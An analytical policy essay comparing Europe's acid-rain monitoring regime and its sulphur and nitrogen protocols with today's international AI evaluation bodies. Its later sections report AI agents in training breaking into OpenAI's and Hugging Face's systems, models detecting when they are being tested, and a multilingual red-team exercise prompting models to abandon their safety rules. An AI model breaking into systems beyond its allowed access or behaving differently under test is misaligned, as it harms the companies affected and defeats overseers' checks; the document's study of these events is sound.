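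The targets excluded the most sensitive 5% of the area in each square of the critical-load map, because protecting it would have been too expensive. Governments also chose to close only 60% of the gap between deposition and critical loads, and some then accepted weaker emission ceilings than the model showed were needed for even that. The protocol openly provides for this, requiring such a party to "make every effort to undertake revised obligations". France and Britain got ten more years than Germany and the Nordic countries to make a similar reduction of around 80% from 1980 levels.

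Poland was in roughly the position of country A. In the RAINS calculations, large cuts there were the most cost-effective for Europe, and Poland's ceiling for 2010 required a reduction of about 66%. But its economy had just emerged from communism, and no fund existed to help it pay. Byrne doubts that such targets were fair and notes that many heavily polluting countries in the region chose not to take part. If Byrne is right, the plan with the lowest calculated cost was not feasible, because it depended on cuts that some governments would not accept.

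The 1994 protocol also set up an Implementation Committee, which came to review compliance with all the convention's protocols. It checks whether governments have reported their data and met their limits, and it reports to the Executive Body. There are no sanctions, but the Executive Body may "express disappointment" in a public decision, and has done so repeatedly to the same few states. This process seems to have worked best at getting states to report. Parties submitted 82% of the reports required under the nitrogen oxides protocol in 1998 and 99% in 2003. Some states took much longer to bring their emissions of nitrogen oxides and organic compounds within the limits.

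### Fifty scenarios for Gothenburg

Sulphur was a simpler case than nitrogen oxides, which acidify soils, over-fertilise them and help form ground-level ozone. Other pollutants contribute to each of these problems, so for the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol modellers extended RAINS to cover four pollutants together: sulphur, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds, which are vapours from sources such as solvents and fuels.

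They calculated at least 50 scenarios before the negotiators accepted one as a starting point. *From joint ambitions to emission reduction commitments* (Maas, 2025), a guide for today's negotiators, compares that scenario with what governments later pledged. The figures below are percentage cuts between 1990 and 2010.

| | Sulphur dioxide, modelled | Sulphur dioxide, pledged | Nitrogen oxides, modelled | Nitrogen oxides, pledged |
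|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 79 | 72 | 63 | 56 |
| Germany | 91 | 90 | 61 | 64 |
| Italy | 81 | 73 | 58 | 52 |
| Poland | 75 | 55 | 47 | 29 |
| Spain | 65 | 65 | 37 | 23 |
| UK | 85 | 84 | 59 | 60 |
| All parties | 71 | 54 | 46 | 38 |

Germany and Britain pledged slightly larger cuts in nitrogen oxides than the model had assigned them, but Poland pledged far smaller cuts in both nitrogen oxides and sulphur. Most of the six listed countries pledged sulphur cuts close to the model's, so much of the overall shortfall must come from countries outside the table. Pledges differed most from the model for ammonia, which comes mainly from farming.

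Maas reminds the negotiators that "Modelled emission reductions are not binding!" and advises them to recalculate everything at home. Even so, the commitments agreed in Gothenburg were more cost-effective than equal percentage cuts or equal emission standards would have been. The model seems to have been useful as a common starting point, with governments having to explain their departures from it. The European Commission thought the commitments too weak and did not sign. The EU joined only in 2003, after adopting stricter ceilings of its own.

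In 2012 the parties amended the protocol, with new commitments for 2020 and the first limits on fine particles. By then the main concern was human health, because large studies had linked these particles to early deaths. Despite this better evidence of harm, governments weakened their commitments during Europe's economic slump, and Byrne finds that the amendment hardly went beyond business as usual.

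### The current revision

The parties decided in December 2023 to revise the protocol again. The agenda includes new emission cuts, further action on black carbon (soot) and ammonia, and whether to address methane at all, according to *Revision of the Gothenburg Protocol* by Spranger (2026), who chairs the group negotiating the text. The modelling now uses GAINS, the successor to RAINS. AirClim explains that GAINS can handle air pollutants and greenhouse gases together.

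GAINS runs indicate that the region as a whole could halve deaths from fine particles between 2015 and 2040, though some countries could not. This target has revived the dispute over who pays. IIASA's modellers tried capping each country's extra costs as a share of its GDP. A cap of 0.5% barely raised the total cost, but tighter caps raised it steeply, until the model had no solution. Even with a cap of about 0.2%, the highest share of GDP paid by any country would be 100 times the lowest.

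The modellers had tested ways of evening out the costs, mainly to make it easier for poorer states to join. None of these methods won much support from decision-makers, according to TFIAM's *Chairs report* (2026), and the Executive Body asked instead for the cheapest plan across the whole region. That choice is defensible, but Poland and its neighbours found the same approach hard to accept in 1994.

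Governments also dispute the inputs to the GAINS model. The Netherlands expects fewer livestock, and so lower ammonia emissions, than GAINS projects. Germany's figures for fine particles omit those that form when hot exhaust gases cool, while GAINS includes them. In 2025, after almost fifty years of joint measurement, the task force complained that parties could not verify the model's emission assumptions, because the European Commission had not released the underlying data on economic activity.

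The parties may repeat the old sequence on a small scale with black carbon. According to AirClim, they support mandatory emissions reporting in the revised protocol but are still discussing collective goals. Civil society groups have warned the parties not to rely too heavily on non-binding approaches. Talks on the new emission commitments were due to begin in October 2026, and the task force expects them to last until 2028.

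## Did the monitoring cause the cuts?

Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80% or more since they peaked between about 1980 and 1990, according to Grennfelt and colleagues. EMEP was taking measurements throughout, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed to the fall because so much else changed in those decades. Communist heavy industry collapsed, several countries replaced coal and oil with gas or nuclear power, West Germans became alarmed about their dying forests, and the European Community (later the EU) passed its own pollution laws.

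### What else brought emissions down

The eastern collapse is the easiest of these to see in the emissions figures. Several communist states signed the 1985 sulphur protocol, but Wettestad reports that in 1989 East Germany's emissions were still higher than in 1980, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had made little progress. Then the regimes fell and factories closed. By 1993 Russia's emissions had fallen by about half, and those of the reunited Germany by nearly as much. Every party to the protocol met the 30% target, and their combined cut was around 48%, but some met the target because their economies had collapsed.

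Energy policy mattered a great deal in the West. France adopted a large nuclear programme in 1974, after the first oil crisis, and the nuclear share of its electricity rose from about a quarter in 1980 to about two-thirds in 1985. British sulphur emissions fell by 37% between 1970 and 1984, apparently because of industrial recession and the spread of natural gas, which contains almost no sulphur. Byrne notes that some scholars attribute the 30% cuts mainly to de-industrialisation and to energy policies unrelated to the protocol.

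Détente, the easing of tensions between East and West in the 1970s, helps explain why the Air Convention exists, because governments had picked the environment as a subject on which the two sides might cooperate. It is a poor explanation for the cuts, because western emissions fell even though relations had worsened again by 1980.

EC law is harder to separate from the convention. Byrne links the EC's 1988 directive on large combustion plants to the Air Convention, and describes EU policy as the driving force among member states after 1992. Some of the cuts that EC law required may therefore have resulted from the convention. But West Germany was pushing for cuts through both the EC and the convention, so both sets of rules may partly reflect German pressure.

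### Why the signers are a poor test

By 1989 the countries that signed the 1985 protocol had, on average, cut sulphur markedly more than those that did not. This comparison has a selection problem, because governments chose whether to sign, and a government that expected its emissions to fall anyway had little to lose by promising a cut. Murdoch and Sandler, in an early version of *A Tale of Two Collectives*, found that more than half of the European states in their sample had already cut sulphur by 30% by the end of 1985. They suggest that these cuts served as a blueprint for the treaty.

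Economists usually address this problem with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in signers' emissions with the change in non-signers' emissions. Suppose that signers' emissions fall from 100 to 70 while non-signers' fall from 100 to 85. The estimated effect of the protocol is the difference between the two falls, 30 − 15 = 15 units. Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2003) explain in *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?* that this estimate is correct only if both groups' emissions would have changed by the same amount without the agreement. If new nuclear plants would have brought signers' emissions down to 75 anyway, the protocol reduced them by only 5 units.

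Bratberg and colleagues applied the method to the 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides and found a modest effect. The results for sulphur conflict. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, found that countries that ratified the 1985 protocol cut their emissions significantly, but that the protocol had no discernible effect. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, found that both the 1985 and 1994 protocols had an effect, but reversed this result in the published version (2011). Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, used a different method and found sizeable effects on both pollutants.

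| Study | Protocol | Data | Method | Estimated effect on signers' emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bratberg and colleagues | Nitrogen oxides, 1988 | 25 European countries, 1980–96 | Difference-in-differences | Cuts 2.4% a year greater |
| Ringquist and Kostadinova | Sulphur, 1985 | 19 European countries, 1980–94 | Difference-in-differences | None discernible |
| Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007 | Sulphur, 1985 and 1994 | 30 European countries, 1960–2002 | Difference-in-differences | Cuts about 3% and 4% a year greater |
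| Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011 | Sulphur, 1985 and 1994 | 30 European countries, 1960–2002 | The same, with a curved trend for each country | None significant |
| Isaksen | Sulphur, 1985 | Global database, from 1970 | Synthetic control | 22% lower after ten years |
| Isaksen | Nitrogen oxides, 1988 | Global database, from 1970 | Synthetic control | 18% lower after ten years |

Bratberg and colleagues (2005) used data for 23 countries from 1985 to 1996 and got a slightly lower estimate, about 2.1% a year.

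Aakvik and Tjøtta's two versions cover the same countries and years, so the choice of model must account for much of the difference. In 2011 they gave each country its own curved trend, in case signers were already on a different path. This is a reasonable precaution, but if a protocol works gradually, its effect looks much like a trend and can be included in the trend estimate by mistake. Isaksen reran a similar model and concluded that the country trends were the main reason for the null result.

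Isaksen instead built an artificial twin for each country that ratified. The twin is a weighted mix of non-ratifying countries, chosen so that its emissions up to the start date follow the real country's as closely as possible. Isaksen also tried to match income and reliance on fossil fuels. The estimated effect in any year is the real country's emissions minus the twin's. For sulphur, the start date was 1980, and after five years the ratifiers' emissions were 23% below their twins'. The combined result is statistically significant at the 1% level, but no single country's result is significant at the 5% level.

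The gap had fully opened by 1985, when governments signed the protocol, and did not grow afterwards. When Isaksen measured from 1987, the year the protocol took effect, instead of 1980, the estimate became small and insignificant. Isaksen's explanation is that governments anticipated the limits, because the 1979 Air Convention was mainly about sulphur. But the study selects its group of countries by a decision they made in 1985 or later, when they could already see how far their emissions had fallen. Matching countries on their 1970s emissions cannot remove this selection effect. Isaksen acknowledges that countries with falling emissions may have been more inclined to ratify, but considers 1980 the natural starting point for judging the convention as a whole.

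France shows the difficulty. When Isaksen ran the same calculation on 42 comparison countries, France had the fifth-largest drop relative to its twin. But the model matched fossil fuel use only in 1980, so it could not account for the reactors France opened over the next five years.

The comparison could also understate what the convention did. Britain, one of the countries Isaksen used most often to build the twins, was under heavy pressure to cut sulphur too, and that pressure may have worked. Isaksen sensibly left out Germany and most of the former communist countries, because the upheavals there would have obscured any effect of a treaty, but this means the estimate excludes some of Europe's largest emitters.

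Other researchers have asked whether governments cut more than their own interests required. Isaksen describes a simulation in which Finus and Tjøtta found that the 1994 sulphur targets were very close to the cuts each state would have chosen for itself, given what the others were doing. On that evidence, the second sulphur protocol mostly committed governments to cuts they were willing to make anyway, despite the modelling behind it.

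### The same network, two pollutants

All these studies test the effect of protocols, not monitoring. Monitoring would be hard to test this way because EMEP's results were available to signers and non-signers alike. Britain and Poland refused to sign the 1985 protocol but took part in the network. If EMEP's data led every government in Europe to cut sulphur a little, a comparison between signers and non-signers would not detect the effect. Isaksen's study comes closest to testing monitoring because many of its comparison countries lie outside Europe, but it cannot separate the effect of monitoring from that of the treaty or the 30% Club.

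Comparing sulphur with nitrogen oxides is more informative, because EMEP produced source–receptor matrices for both in the 1980s, yet most governments cut sulphur and struggled to cut nitrogen oxides. Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997) tried to explain the difference in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, using data on 25 European countries. Their model assumes that each government weighs its income and the price of cuts against the pollution that lands on its own territory, including pollution from its neighbours. The model fitted sulphur well and nitrogen oxides less well.

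The earlier version gives the reasons in more detail. In 1980 power stations and industry produced about 85% of the sulphur, and governments could give orders to a few large utilities, many of which they owned. More than half of the nitrogen oxides came from vehicles, which belonged to millions of drivers. Sulphur also falls closer to its source. Belgium emitted 226,000 tonnes in 1985, of which 42,800 fell on Belgium and only 1,100 on Denmark, so Belgians got some of the benefit of their own cuts. Nitrogen oxides travel further, which gives a government more reason to leave the cutting to others. Murdoch and Sandler found signs of such free riding for both pollutants. The more a country's neighbours cut, the less it cut its own emissions, and the effect was stronger for nitrogen oxides.

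Twelve states pledged in 1988 to cut nitrogen oxides by 30%, but only three kept the pledge. In the mid-1990s, Wettestad thought that only Austria, Denmark and Switzerland were reasonably on schedule. The comparison with sulphur is imperfect, because EMEP had started with sulphur and scientists understood nitrogen less well. Still, it suggests that data help governments make fairly cheap cuts, and help much less when the costs fall on millions of motorists.

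Participation was uneven too. Turkey joined the Air Convention but, by 2018, had ratified none of its protocols on sulphur, nitrogen oxides or organic compounds. Its sulphur emissions rose by 28% between 1980 and 1989. Many states in eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia have stayed out of the later protocols. Joint measurement led these countries to join the convention but has not yet led to much more. Byrne thinks non-binding agreements might serve them better, partly by giving them leverage to get money and technical help from richer members.

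### Did the data change anyone's mind?

The statistics cannot isolate the effect of monitoring, so the case that it caused the cuts rests on what happened inside particular governments. Levy (1993) makes the best-known version of this case in *European acid rain*, calling the Air Convention's method "tote-board diplomacy", after the public display of running totals at a racecourse or charity drive. Governments declared targets and reported their emissions every year, and anyone could see who was behind. EMEP supplied much of the information used for this comparison.

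Levy's main example is Britain, which refused to sign the protocol in 1985. It changed course the next year, when its state electricity board decided to fit sulphur-removing equipment to three power stations. Levy argues that the government would very probably not have adopted its sulphur measures without the protocol, because the protocol became a landmark in the domestic debate. In Levy's view, anyone who denies this must believe that pressure from Norway and Sweden would have been enough on its own.

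Another possible cause of the cuts is pressure from West Germany, which had been pushing for EC limits on large power stations since 1984. In 1988 Britain accepted a directive that required it to cut sulphur from existing plants by 20% by 1993 and 60% by 2003. Wettestad quotes the political scientists Boehmer-Christiansen and Skea, who credit this pressure rather than Scandinavia's. They point out that Scandinavia had conclusive evidence of damage from British emissions, while West Germany was relatively unaffected by them. The EC wanted its members to bear similar costs. If Boehmer-Christiansen and Skea are right, British policy changed because of competition between industries, and evidence of who was polluting whom had little influence.

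The EC talks and the protocol both preceded the 1986 decision, so the dates alone don't show what caused it. Levy accepts that German pressure mattered from 1988. Wettestad concludes that international pressure as a whole was quite important, given how little the British public cared, but he doesn't say how much each source of pressure contributed. In any case, the new policy explains only part of Britain's 37% cut between 1980 and 1993, because the government had put little of it into practice by 1993.

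West Germany's change of policy is a clearer test of Levy's argument, and it supports the argument less well. The country had taken part in the OECD project, so its officials had seen the evidence on long-range transport early. But Sprinz and Wahl find in *Reversing Course* that the Scandinavian warnings and demand for a 30% cut had no impact on West German policy. The government assumed that the country's ecosystems were suffering little.

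West Germany changed its position because of damage at home. In November 1981 the magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a three-part series on dying forests. By the autumn of 1982 an official report had found damage in 7.7% of the country's forest area, and later surveys put the figure at 10% in 1983 and 17% in 1984. The Green Party was also starting to do well in state and federal elections. By June 1983 West Germany was actively supporting the 30% cut it had resisted, and it imposed strict rules on its own large power stations the same year. Sprinz and Wahl stress that German authorities decided on all their major programmes before they signed the corresponding protocols.

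So measurement did change West German policy, but the measurements came from national forest surveys, and the convention's own forest programme began only in 1985. The government also acted before scientists had settled the cause. It then spent about 250 million marks on some 660 research projects, which concluded that air pollution was only one of many factors killing the trees. If it had waited for that answer, it would have delayed the cuts for most of the decade and might have lost political support for them.

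### Research as a reason to wait

Governments that did not want to cut emissions could ask for more research, and several did. West Germany did so in the late 1970s, when it had no national target for sulphur.

The Central Electricity Generating Board, which owned Britain's power stations, paid for almost half of British acid rain research in the early 1980s. By 1983 or 1984 hardly anyone still disputed that sulphur crossed borders, and the debate had shifted to whether it did any harm where it landed. A House of Commons committee declared in 1984 that enough was known to justify action. The same year the Department of the Environment argued for joining the 30% Club at a crucial meeting, but the board argued successfully that the science was too uncertain. Wettestad cites the suspicion that uncertainty was a "fig leaf" for economic interests. The board estimated that a 30% cut would cost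 £2 billion and raise electricity costs by 10%. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, calculated that the board could cut its emissions by 60% for a 4% rise in prices. Nobody seems to have produced an independent estimate.

Missing data also helped the board. Until the late 1980s, monitoring stations did not cover much of rural Britain, including Wales, which turned out to be one of the areas acid rain had damaged most.

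In 1980 the US Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, which ran for ten years and cost roughly half a billion dollars. For most of that time the Reagan administration answered demands for sulphur cuts by saying that more research had to come first. Congress legislated large cuts in 1990, before the programme had published its final assessment but after some of its findings had come out.

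Research can delay action, but it can also help change policy. The British board funded a joint project with Norwegian and Swedish scientists on how acid rain affects soil and fish. The project's first results, and a visit to Scandinavia by the board's chairman, Lord Marshall, apparently contributed to the change of policy in 1986. The research may have persuaded the board because the board had paid for it. But for several years before that, research gave the board a respectable reason to do nothing, and no agreement obliged Britain to decide anything by a fixed date.

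### How much of the argument survives

The claim that shared data narrows disagreement holds up best among the premises behind measuring first. By the mid-1980s, even British officials, who had every reason to keep the question open, had largely stopped disputing that sulphur travelled long distances. But the data settled only that question. Once EMEP had shown that British sulphur reached Norway, the dispute moved to how it affected fish there.

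The premise that disputes about facts block agreement fits West Germany, which resisted limits as long as it thought its own forests were safe. It fits Britain less well, because other countries accounted for only about a tenth of the acidity in British rain. A perfectly informed British government could still have objected to paying for cuts that mostly helped its neighbours.

The evidence that joint work builds trust and skill is thin. The British-Scandinavian project and the cooperation between the modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow are good examples, but no study has tried to measure how much either contributed to later agreements.

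There is real but modest support for the premise that shared monitoring makes binding limits easier to agree. Without source–receptor matrices, negotiators could not have worked out different ceilings for different countries in 1994 and 1999, and campaigners would have had less evidence with which to shame governments. Nobody knows how many tonnes of sulphur this removed. Much of the 80% fall would probably have happened without EMEP, because of bankruptcies in eastern Europe, French nuclear reactors and German domestic law.

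The case gives even less support to the idea that measurement has to come before limits. The 30% Club did not derive its figure from EMEP's data, and West Germany regulated its power stations while its scientists were still arguing. The subject of the measurements may have mattered more than their timing. West German officials had known for years how far sulphur travelled, but they acted within about two years of the first alarming reports on their own trees. If governments respond to AI in the same way, a shared body might influence them more by documenting harm inside their own borders than by showing what their companies' models could do to other countries.

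## Which international bodies already do part of this for AI?

No international body yet measures AI the way EMEP measures sulphur, but three do part of the work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel, consists of 40 experts who review research for all UN members. A separate group of experts writes the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned and which covers a narrower set of risks. Both groups only review what others have measured. The third body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), links government institutes that have jointly tested a few AI models.

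### Forty experts for the whole UN

UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The General Assembly set the Panel's rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel issues one report a year, "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and adds shorter thematic briefs as it sees fit. Its work must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and it may not deal with military AI. The resolution does not require the Panel to test models.

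The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. No country may have more than two nationals on the Panel, and the United States and China each have two. The Panel's first report (2026) counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else. Nationals of the two countries that produced 88% of the models therefore hold a tenth of the seats. This suits a panel that exists partly to serve the many governments that lack the technical staff to assess frontier models themselves, though it would be odd for a body that set limits.

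The Panel has no guaranteed income. UN staff support it out of existing resources, and the General Assembly invited voluntary contributions. The first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. The secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without them. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms during the session that begins in September 2027, when the Panel will be only eighteen months into its work.

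The Panel's experts first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They were much faster than the IPCC, partly because no government has to approve the Panel's text. The Panel also requires only broad consensus, so no member has to endorse every point.

The deadline was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Guterres in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) as urging leaders to use the shared evidence to "act together, and without delay". The Dialogue is a weak instrument for that. It brings governments, companies and other groups together for at most two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary of the discussion. The second, in New York in May 2027, goes slightly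 further, because its co-chairs must consult governments about common understandings on the priorities for international AI governance. The Panel's next annual report will feed into that meeting.

### Borrowed measurements

The July report covers seven areas, from AI capabilities to child safety, and takes its figures from other people's work. Its main chart of capabilities shows the best scores on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On one, Humanity's Last Exam, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The research organisation Epoch AI collected the benchmark scores, and Stanford University's AI Index supplied the count of notable models. The Panel can only decide whether to cite a figure, whereas EMEP's chemical centre could send a laboratory another sample when its figures looked odd.

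The Panel also has no right to examine unreleased models. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and according to the Panel, "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Its members want something closer to the independent testing of drugs and aircraft. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. The Panel, whose purpose is to supply evidence, is therefore raising a concern close to the objection that measuring first takes too long.

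### The September brief

The Panel's first thematic brief shows how quickly the Panel can respond to events. OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. Between May and July 2026, these agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the Panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which examines the incident as evidence of how people could lose control of AI. The brief came out less than three months after the incident ended, though the Panel released it as an "advance unedited version" to have it ready for a gathering of world leaders in New York.

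The Panel could move that fast because others had already investigated. It relied on disclosures by the two companies, wider research, and an independent inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. If the companies had disclosed nothing, the Panel would have had little to write about. EMEP also depended on governments' own emission figures, but it could compare them with readings from stations downwind.

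The brief contains a good argument for pooling information. AI failures can cross borders, and no single company or country sees enough of them to spot every pattern. The Panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage their risks. In keeping with the mandate, it made no recommendations and left governments to draw their own conclusions.

### Complaints about the Panel's framing

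Some of the Panel's critics think its supposedly neutral language favours the AI industry. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared the definition of AI in the July report with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". In 2023 it changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives", dropping the reference to humans. The EU's AI Act kept the new phrase in 2024 but specified that AI systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which at least implies a designer. The Panel's version describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from experience, and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio argues that a definition that leaves out people will lead to policies that overlook who is responsible for AI.

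One possible reply is that the General Assembly told the Panel not to prescribe policy, and who should answer for the harm an AI system does is a policy question. A scientific definition can therefore describe what the systems do and leave responsibility to legislators. The rest of the report also discusses companies. The Panel points out that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector and that private firms decide on safeguards and release. Salvaggio approvingly quotes its statement that the "primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions".

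The reply is only partly convincing, because the mandate allows statements of fact, and it is a fact that people design AI systems and choose their goals. The omission probably matters little in a report that names the companies elsewhere, but it could matter more if governments copied the definition into law. A monitoring body would also need to connect what it measures to whoever is responsible. EMEP's rain samples became much more useful to negotiators once the source–receptor matrix showed which country the sulphur had come from.

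In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar complaint about the September brief. They think that OpenAI's agents did what their training and surroundings made likely, and that the Panel should have treated the break-in as a failure of security and oversight for which the company could be liable. In their view, the Panel's focus on whether the agents' goals matched human intentions makes an ordinary corporate failure look like a technical mystery.

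The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), first gives the immediate lesson, that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", then turns to the "more insidious" worry about how companies train agents. The brief also covers liability, but the Panel notes that it is hard to establish what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care. Tucker and colleagues barely dispute what the agents did. As with British sulphur in the 1980s, the argument is mostly about what the events mean and who should pay. The founders of the Air Convention avoided part of that argument by leaving liability out of the treaty, but OpenAI's critics are unlikely to accept the same solution.

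### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN Panel. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for it, and experts published the first edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, is also one of the UN Panel's two co-chairs. At least two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 edition. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than agreement between the modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow, which had separate staffs and models.

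More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, about 30 of them as writers. Twenty-nine governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but cannot dictate the text. China nominated a member and the United States did not, although many of the writers work at American universities and institutes. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed drafts. Like the UN Panel, the writers assess existing research, recommend no policies and have no special access to unreleased models.

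Britain has far more responsibility for the report than any other country. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, the British government commissioned it and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat. Staff at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, help run it. This simple arrangement has produced two large reports in just over a year, but the series might not survive if the British government's priorities change.

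A yearly report is slow by the standards of AI, so the team published two shorter "key updates" in the autumn of 2025. According to the news agency AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the second update, on managing risk, found that the number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled that year, though it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked. Even with these updates, some figures go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the team put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. By July the UN Panel's figure for conversational AI was over a billion. The two counts may not cover quite the same products, but the February figure was probably much too low by the summer.

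The 2026 edition of the Safety Report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, or loss of control. To avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work, it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the first edition included. This makes it more relevant than the Panel's work to a body that measures frontier models. The report also finds that AI models have become better at detecting when they are being tested, so tests before release could miss dangerous capabilities.

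### The Network's joint tests

The Network is the only one of the three that has produced measurements. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Shortly before the launch, the think tank IAPS noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the members had not yet decided on its priorities or structure. The members still have no treaty or common laboratory, and national institutes do the work with their own budgets.

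They carried out the first joint test in time for the launch. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the testing of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general academic knowledge, ability to work in several languages, and how often it made things up when it should have kept to a given text. The main finding was that small differences in how the institutes ran a test could change the results. This was in effect an intercalibration using a model instead of rainwater, and it revealed the same kind of problem that EMEP had with its stations.

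Singapore's institute led the second exercise in early 2025, to test whether models' safeguards work outside English. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two models whose weights anyone can download. They used ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts were meant to get the models to help with violent or non-violent crime, violate privacy or intellectual property, or abandon their safety rules. People and another AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the agreement between the human and automated graders both varied with the language and the type of harm. An institute that trusted the automated grader in every language could therefore have misjudged how safe a model was.

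In the third exercise, in mid-2025, the participants tested AI agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and Britain led tests of their hacking skills. This time the participants included some closed models and took the tasks from public benchmarks. They said they were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored.

The institutes learned a good deal about testing from these exercises, but didn't produce a record of AI capabilities over time. The models, tasks and languages changed each time, so nobody can compare the first exercise with the third. EMEP, by contrast, could show that sulphur was falling because its stations kept measuring the same thing. The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed among the participants in the other two.

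None of the three exercises involved an unreleased model, but individual members sometimes get early access through their own agreements with companies. In 2024, for example, the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. That is closer to what a monitoring body would do, but the two governments arranged it without the rest of the Network.

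### A new name and a manual

The members met again in San Diego in late 2025 and removed the word "safety" from the group's name. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. This is fairly good for a measurement-first proposal, because a cautious government can more easily join a body that only measures. However, the Network's stated purpose is now to build trust in AI and encourage its adoption, and its stated aims do not include gathering evidence for future limits.

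The Network's members completed their first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It came out twenty months after the Network began and is a manual for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can mark. NIST, the American standards institute, had published an earlier list of agreed practices and open questions.

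Suppose two institutes want to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions. Under the guidance, they first write down what they are measuring and why. They then choose a benchmark, checking that it isn't so easy that every good model gets top marks, or so widely available that the model may have seen the answers in training. Both must mark the answers by the same criteria, but they need not always use the same prompts, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. To find the most a model can do, they should adjust the prompts until it performs its best, and record every change. If they use an AI model to mark the answers, they should check a sample of its marks against human judgement.

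Two institutes could follow the guidance on prompts faithfully and still get different results, because one was better at drawing out the model's abilities. The amount of sulphur a rain gauge collects depends less on the technician's skill.

The guidance also leaves out much of what worries governments. It does not cover agents in any depth, and it omits attempts to break a model's safeguards, how a model tends to behave, and whether it makes a person more capable of doing harm. It also does not explain how to interpret results. The Network's first manual was therefore for testing models that answer questions, in the same summer that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Britain's AI Security Institute announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that agents would get particular attention next.

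Nobody has to follow the guidance. Most of EMEP's laboratories were also slow to adopt its manual, and intercalibration had to make up for it. The Network could run a similar exercise by regularly sending all its members the same model and questions.

Suggestions from two members bear on whether the results could be shared and whether anyone would use them. AISI describes a Canadian proposal for evaluators to publish their aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. This sensible advice raises a problem for the measurement-first sequence, in which governments would start testing before agreeing on what they might decide.

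### Set against EMEP

| | EMEP | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Measure and model air pollution | Review research on civilian AI | Review research on risks from the most capable AI | Improve and agree on methods for testing AI |
| Members | States from both Cold War blocs | 40 experts, including two Americans and two Chinese | Over 100 experts, with advisers from 29 states, including China but not the United States | Nine states and the EU, including the United States but not China |
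| Money | Voluntary at first, treaty contributions from 1988 | UN staff and voluntary donations | Commissioned by Britain | Members' own institutes |
| Own measurements | Yes, most of them daily | None | None | Three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025 |
| Speed | Continuous sampling, yearly emission reports | Yearly report, first brief within three months of an incident | Yearly report and interim updates | First full guidance after 20 months |
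| Access to unreleased models | Does not apply (governments reported their own emissions) | None | None | None in the joint exercises, some for individual members |

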